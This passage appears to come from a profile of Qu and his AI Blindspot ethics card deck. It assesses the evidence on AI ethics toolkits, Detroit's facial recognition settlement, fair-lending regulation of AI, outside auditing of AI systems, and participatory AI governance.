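No one seems to have published an evaluation of AI Blindspot, and the team doesn't seem to have published results from MozFest. The best available evidence comes from research on similar tools.

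It isn't even clear how many people use these tools. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) cites studies showing that practitioners seldom use the growing number of AI ethics toolkits. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier research, but also found that many more practitioners have reported using toolkits, guidelines and checklists since 2023. Their account is probably the better guide to recent years, because it covers far more studies and tracks change over time. Still, people who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so use across the industry may be lower than these studies suggest.

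The fact that practitioners use these tools doesn't prove that the tools help, either. Of the 161 papers, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they provide plenty of evidence about what practitioners think of the tools but very little about whether the tools make products fairer. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which publishes its own fairness toolkit, but they don't describe the results favorably.

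More than 100 of the papers found that the tools were too abstract for everyday work. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, likewise blame abstract language, poor accessibility and a lack of practical guidance. AI Blindspot does well on language and accessibility, since its cards are short and use real examples, but it does worse on guidance. "Conducting 'red team' exercises", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is a sensible suggestion, but a developer who has never run one will need much more instruction.

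The larger obstacle is the companies. More than 120 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work too little support compared with building and releasing products. Practitioners described short deadlines, understaffed teams and checks that became box-ticking. Qu likewise told Stanford HAI that developers felt too junior to change a product. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) passes on a recommendation that future toolkits treat ethics as a collective process covering business decisions as well as design. The MozFest workshop did this only through role-play, with executive as one of the roles.

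This weakens the argument that the cards are cheap. Reading them costs almost nothing, but to act on them a company has to find affected people, pay experts and perhaps delay a launch. Deng and colleagues found that companies usually consult users late, after settling the main features, and that attempts to bring in outside experts have failed for lack of time and money. The cards probably work best in a team that has some power to change its plans but hasn't thought of the problem. In other teams, they may prompt a good discussion without changing the product.

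### Which cards still fit in 2026?

Calderon and colleagues wrote that most so-called AI consisted of "simple, imperfect models". That was a fair description of many systems in 2019, such as programs that score loan applications. It doesn't fit the general-purpose models of 2026, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Companies also build many different products on the same model.

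Abusability and Privacy carry over easily. Malicious users can do more with a more capable model, and people often type personal information into chatbots. Right to Contest still applies wherever an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people. Purpose is still a good question for a hospital or employer that wants to use a model, but it is harder for the developer to answer without knowing everything customers will do with the model.

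The Optimization Criteria card fits chatbots less well. Its warning about choosing a bad measure is just as useful, but calculating an F1 score requires a right answer for each case, and a request for career advice has no single right answer. The advice on the Explainability card is to choose a model that is easier to interpret, such as logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of factors, but nobody can build a chatbot that way.

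The Discrimination by Proxy card's advice to remove suspicious features mostly doesn't work for general-purpose models, but its advice to test still does. If an employer asks such a model to rank CVs, there is no table of features to delete from. The model processes the whole text and may have learned associations with gender from its training data. But the employer can submit the same CV twice, once with "women's chess club" and once with "chess club", and repeat this with many CVs to see whether the scores differ.

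Testing for bias is harder when the output isn't a score. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can produce almost anything and it is unclear which groups it might affect. Most fairness software is built for systems that sort cases into categories. Newer tools may help. Farsight, which its designers developed with ten practitioners, prompts developers to think about possible harms while they are building a prototype on a language model. But most of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, which ends in August 2025, concerns older kinds of AI, so its lessons may not apply to newer models.

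The Representative Data and Generalization Error cards are also harder to apply when an employer rents a model, because the deck assumes that one team plans, builds and deploys the system. The employer may not know what data went into the model, and the developer may never see the CVs. The employer could check whether its own applicants resemble those in its tests, but only the developer could say whom the training data left out.

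## From persuading companies to equipping the public

Qu and his teammates first took AI Blindspot to its intended users, Silicon Valley technology teams. It was "an uphill battle", he told Stanford HAI in December 2020. Some developers were willing to use the cards but felt too junior to influence the product or the business plan. Others referred him to their company's existing AI ethics team. The ethics specialists often found the cards too rudimentary, although they had trouble spreading their own knowledge to the rest of the company. Qu knew of this problem through his co-founder Dan Taber, who was building an AI ethics team at Indeed, the job-search company.

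Qu concluded that self-regulation, meaning companies setting and enforcing their own rules, was at "a dead end". He called this a personal opinion and said he had no data to support it. The caveat is fair, because a company can turn down the card deck and still take ethics seriously, and a specialist who finds the cards rudimentary may have better tools. It is more worrying that the specialists couldn't get their colleagues to use what they knew, but Qu didn't say at how many companies he had seen this.

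The people he met at Stanford also changed his mind. According to Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, where he was a fellow from 2019 to 2021, he arrived as a technologist building tools for other technologists. The other fellows worked with civil society organisations, meaning non-profits, community groups and campaigns outside government and business. Compared with their work, he came to see an engineer's tool as too procedural and lacking in conviction and courage.

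In early 2021, Qu moderated a Stanford panel that included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired the month before (Wei and Klegar, 2021, *Even if you can do it, should you?*). Gebru said that the people companies hire to lead diversity work "don't have any power." Qu replied that being "passively complicit" was more pernicious than being intentionally malicious, and said this culture was one of his reasons for leaving Silicon Valley.

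Qu didn't think legislation would be easy. He joked to Stanford HAI that you need a permit to remodel a bathroom but not to release an AI system. But when congressional staff asked him how to word a law, he had no idea how to use "a scalpel instead of a hammer", which left public pressure as the remaining option.

### Eleven cards and a childlike AI

The later deck, on an MIT Media Lab website, has the original nine cards plus two more in a new stage called Monitoring. One, Consultation, is a call for public participation at every step. According to the other, Oversight, ethical principles are futile unless somebody monitors and enforces them, and a diverse body should have formal authority to do so. A developer can act on most of the original nine cards, at least in a small way, but can't set up a body with power over their own employer. The new cards therefore make more sense for a campaigner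 or a city council.

Qu's team also worked with the design studio And Also Too and the Consentful Tech Project to make "What kind of AI are we raising?", a version for people with no technical background. Rubenstein says the materials use art and storytelling to present AI as a "child-like being" that absorbs the values and biases of the people around it. Qu also compared AI to a puppet whose makers pull the strings, perhaps without realising it.

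Comparing AI to a child suggests that many people share responsibility for it, while comparing it to a puppet places responsibility with whoever holds the strings. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of a book by De Kai that also asks readers to parent AI, objects that parents control a child's early environment, while users of a platform have no such control. Liking more varied posts may improve one person's feed but does almost nothing to the algorithm. This criticism applies less to Qu, whose materials were for organising campaigns, but the puppet still better represents who can change an AI system today.

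### Facial recognition in Detroit

Qu's test case for the new approach was Detroit, where the city council kept paying for police facial recognition despite protests from the Detroit Community Technology Project, a grassroots group. He told Stanford HAI that he was piloting AI Blindspot there with Tawana Petty, who directed the group's data justice program. The Social Science Research Council, which later gave Petty a fellowship, describes her as a social justice organiser who works on racial justice, data privacy and consent.

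The pilot doesn't seem to have produced a published result. The Stanford lab's list of work from his fellowship contains nothing from Detroit, and it isn't clear how far the pilot got. Detroit's rules did change, but according to the public record, a lawsuit led to the change.

Detroit's police bought the software in 2017 for $1 million and had no policy on its use for two years, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. In 2020 they arrested Robert Williams after the software picked out the wrong man. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took up his case, and the city settled in June 2024. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main terms:

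- Police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must learn about the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

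The rules about lineups address a real problem. The software searches a set of photos for the face most like the one in a blurry video still. If the culprit isn't in the set, it can still return an innocent person who looks like him. Police then show a witness that person's photo beside five others, and the witness naturally picks the one who looks like the culprit. The police now seem to have two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same resemblance.

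The police didn't accept that they had ignored the problem. In a statement to Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024), the department said only general policies had applied when officers arrested Williams, and it had since written a specific one requiring three independent sign-offs. But Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* dates the first specific policy to 2019, before the arrest. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) states that the city admitted no liability.

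According to a summary by the ACLU (2024), a federal court can enforce the settlement's rules for four years, until about June 2028. During that time, the department may not weaken the rules and must tell the ACLU of Michigan before changing them. Police used the software 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, and Biometric Update reports that only one of the nine searches was productive. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, told BridgeDetroit that she wanted the software kept as a last resort.

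Campaigners in Detroit wanted the city to stop using facial recognition, but it hasn't. Milwaukee's police have stopped, but Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that cases involving past use are still in the courts there. A ban alone doesn't help people whom police have already identified with the software. Detroit is at least looking for such people through its audit, since the police department has to tell prosecutors about any case that relied on the software alone or on the software and a lineup.

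### AI and lending

Qu's other Stanford project was about loans, and he had personal reasons for it. He told Rubenstein that when he was in high school, someone stole his parents' identities and ran up thousands of dollars of debt. His parents didn't speak much English, so he spent many hours on the phone trying to restore their credit. After university he tried to start a small business and found it nearly impossible to get a loan.

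He planned to use AI Blindspot to examine lenders such as Upstart, which uses machine learning and unconventional data to judge borrowers. He would interview product teams, regulators, consumer advocates and borrowers, write a primer, and take the findings to journalists. The Stanford center that co-sponsored the fellowship expected the main contribution to be a way to monitor disparate impact. A lender's rule has a disparate impact if it is the same for everyone on paper but disadvantages one group without a good enough business reason.

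Neither the primer nor the monitoring system appears in the Stanford lab's list of results. The list does include a letter to five federal financial regulators, which AI Blindspot signed in July 2021 along with more than 40 other organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021) names the signatories but doesn't show who wrote which parts, so the letter is better evidence of which groups Qu was associated with than of his own findings.

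The letter, *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), came seven months after Qu had said he didn't know how to word a regulation, and it is much more specific than a card. Banking guidance defined "model risk" as the risk that a bad model would hurt the bank, and the letter asked regulators to include discrimination against customers. It also asked regulators to test for less discriminatory alternatives. For example, if one model approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of black applicants, and another predicts defaults equally well but approves 58 and 52 per cent, a lender should have to look for the second.

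For a while, regulators moved in this direction. In April 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and three other agencies promised to enforce anti-discrimination law against automated systems, according to RegReport's *Seeing potential trouble ahead with AI, agencies vow to enforce anti-discrimination laws* (2023). But in April 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and that November the bureau proposed removing the disparate-impact test from its equal-credit rules. Lenders still may not deliberately treat borrowers differently because of race or sex, but a model that doesn't use race as an input can produce a disparate impact, which is what Qu had wanted to monitor.

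Some in Congress want to go further. HeySoCal's *California advocates fight for more oversight of AI* reports that 64 groups oppose a bill that would let financial firms apply for regulatory waivers when they deploy AI. One of the groups is TechEquity Collaborative, which signed the 2021 letter.

### Can companies police themselves?

A company can inspect its own system, which outsiders usually can't, and one change to a product reaches every customer. For example, Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police, announced tighter rules and audit checks in August 2026 after some officers had abused its system (Stoddard, 2026, *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash*). By October, when Detroit was debating the future of its own Flock cameras, the company was saying that its audit tool would become mandatory by the end of the year (CBS News, *Questions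 remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit*). By comparison, the Williams settlement took years of litigation and binds one police department.

Flock acted after a public backlash, though, and it can withdraw the limits it set for itself, whereas Detroit's police can't drop their limits before 2028. Flock's case fits Qu's description of civil society as a "counterweight" better than it fits the idea of a dead end. Companies have also done more internally than he saw in 2020. Deng and colleagues, for example, found growing use of responsible AI tools. Self-regulation probably works when someone outside the company can impose consequences for doing nothing, and Gebru's experience suggests that an internal ethics team can't do this.

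### Auditing a system from outside

Qu wanted civil society organisations to investigate and audit AI systems, but companies rarely let them look inside. Outsiders can sometimes test a system without that access. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate researcher at MIT, tried a face recognition program on herself with a camera and found that it didn't detect her face unless she put on a white mask.

Lending is harder to test. A campaign group could send 200 matched pairs of testers to ask a lender for terms. Both testers in a pair would report the same income and debts, but one would give an address in a mostly black neighbourhood. If the lender made offers to 120 of the testers with other addresses and 90 of those from the mostly black neighbourhood, the gap of 15 percentage points would be very unlikely to be chance. The group would have found it without seeing the lender's code.

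If the lender's model also reads a year of each applicant's bank transactions, the testers can't check how it uses them, because they have no such history to offer. Their test could show no bias while real applicants from the same neighbourhood lose points for sending money abroad or using a cheque-cashing shop. The group could report that result in good faith, and the lender would gladly quote it.

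Outsiders can expose a harm without access, but they usually need some legal power behind them to find out how common it is. That is why the 2021 letter called on regulators to make lenders disclose information about their models, and called for an independent assessment of each lender's fair-lending risks. In Detroit, the public knows that police ran nine searches in 2025 because the Board of Police Commissioners, which has official standing that a campaign group lacks, reported it. The ACLU didn't need to take the software apart, because it could go to court with the case of a man whom police had wrongly arrested.

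### Is biased AI easier to fix than biased people?

Qu told Stanford HAI that he was optimistic that biased AI could be fixed, whereas human imperfections were "idiosyncratic and difficult to fix". There are good reasons for this view. An auditor with access to a model can run the same loan application through it twice, changing a single detail, and see exactly how the result changes, whereas a loan officer who sees the same file twice will remember it. A bank with 50 prejudiced officers has to address 50 slightly different biases, but it can correct one model for every branch on the same day. Qu also suggested to Rubenstein that AI could be tuned to favour equity, much as some government programs give preference to veterans or minority-owned businesses.

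Some consumer advocates share part of his optimism. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, another signatory of the 2021 letter, later joined lending firms in urging regulators to use AI to detect and remove discrimination. In their joint letter, which the coalition published, they argued that machine learning could score people whom older methods had excluded, even with ordinary credit data. The lending firms had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the coalition usually criticises lenders.

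Detroit is an awkward case for Qu's view because the city corrected its officers' conduct rather than the biased AI. The settlement changed what officers could do and provided for them to learn about the software's higher error rate for people of colour, but it didn't require anyone to repair the software. The police had bought it from a company in South Carolina and probably couldn't have retrained it if they had wanted to.

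A rule against arresting someone on a match alone doesn't make an officer less prejudiced, so Qu may still be right that minds are harder to change than models. But most of the harm comes from what people do, and institutions have long experience restraining that. Also, a model being easier to change helps only if someone with access to it wants to change it. If its owner sees no problem, the model can keep making the same mistake at every branch, which is worse than having one bad loan officer.

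### Research on political information

Qu's doctoral research at Northeastern, under the political scientist David Lazer, mostly covers other subjects. Harvard University's *Publications* lists talks from 2022 on ranking influential social media users and on how political memes travel from Reddit to Twitter, both subjects close to Keepr's. In a 2024 talk on where election deniers get their news, he argued that the movement shifted to places such as Truth Social, messaging apps and podcasts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, when platforms banned accounts and police watched more closely.

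Qu plans three papers for his dissertation, which he outlines in *How Political Information Travels, and What It Does to Trust in Institutions* (2026), the summary of a proposal talk listed for 14 September 2026. One measures how far political conspiracy claims spread through private messages, which neither platforms nor researchers can normally see. Another examines why Americans have lost confidence in public institutions. It finds that confidence in scientists has hardly moved, while trust in government agencies shifts from one party's supporters to the other's at each election. The last paper maps which channels can be measured and who can be held responsible for them, then simulates what happens to a false claim and its correction as audiences move to channels hidden from view.

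The summary mentions AI assistants only as another place where people get news. But the dissertation and his attempt to equip auditors face the same difficulty. The rules for online speech depend on somebody being able to see the speech, just as a right to contest a loan decision depends on somebody being able to see how the lender made it.

### The ends of AI

In 2023 Bloomsbury published a chapter by Qu in *The Ends of Knowledge*, a book about the purposes and endpoints of academic fields. The citation on his Harvard site credits the chapter, "The Ends Of Artificial Intelligence," to Qu and Rudy, and lists Rachael Scarborough King as the book's only editor. Rudy may have been the book's other editor rather than Qu's coauthor, because King and Seth Rudy wrote an essay together that year under the book's title.

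The chapter's abstract describes AI's possibilities as boundless and predicts that AI will upset the global order and social hierarchies. According to the abstract, some of the people who steer AI's "telos", or ultimate purpose, will protect vested interests, and others will uphold social justice. The greatest challenge is to set up ethical governance that protects freedom and fairness. The first card deck, by contrast, called most AI "simple, imperfect models".

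The abstract also says that the future of humanity is at stake. In context, this is a claim about who will govern AI and for whose benefit. The abstract doesn't mention extinction, and Qu doesn't seem to have published a view on that risk.

Qu advocates participatory AI governance, in which the people affected by AI systems help decide how those systems are built, used and overseen. Winthrop House, the Harvard residence where he belongs to the senior common room, describes it as the culmination of his career. It is easiest to picture for a system like Detroit's, which involves one city, one police department and a board of commissioners that residents can complain to in person.

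A general-purpose model has no such boundary. At a Harvard conference on gender and AI, Catherine D'Ignazio asked who in the audience had had any democratic input into ChatGPT, and nobody raised a hand, according to Harvard Magazine's *Taking the Fight for Equality into the AI Era* (2025). Users of such a model live all over the world and disagree about what it should do. The Consultation card tells developers to seek meaningful input but doesn't explain whom to ask when that might mean everybody, or what to do when those people disagree.

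### His present post

Qu most likely kept his Harvard lectureship when he became the Doris Duke Foundation's chief technology officer. Harvard Kennedy School also still lists him as a PhD candidate. The foundation's *People* page doesn't include him, but it doesn't include the president either.
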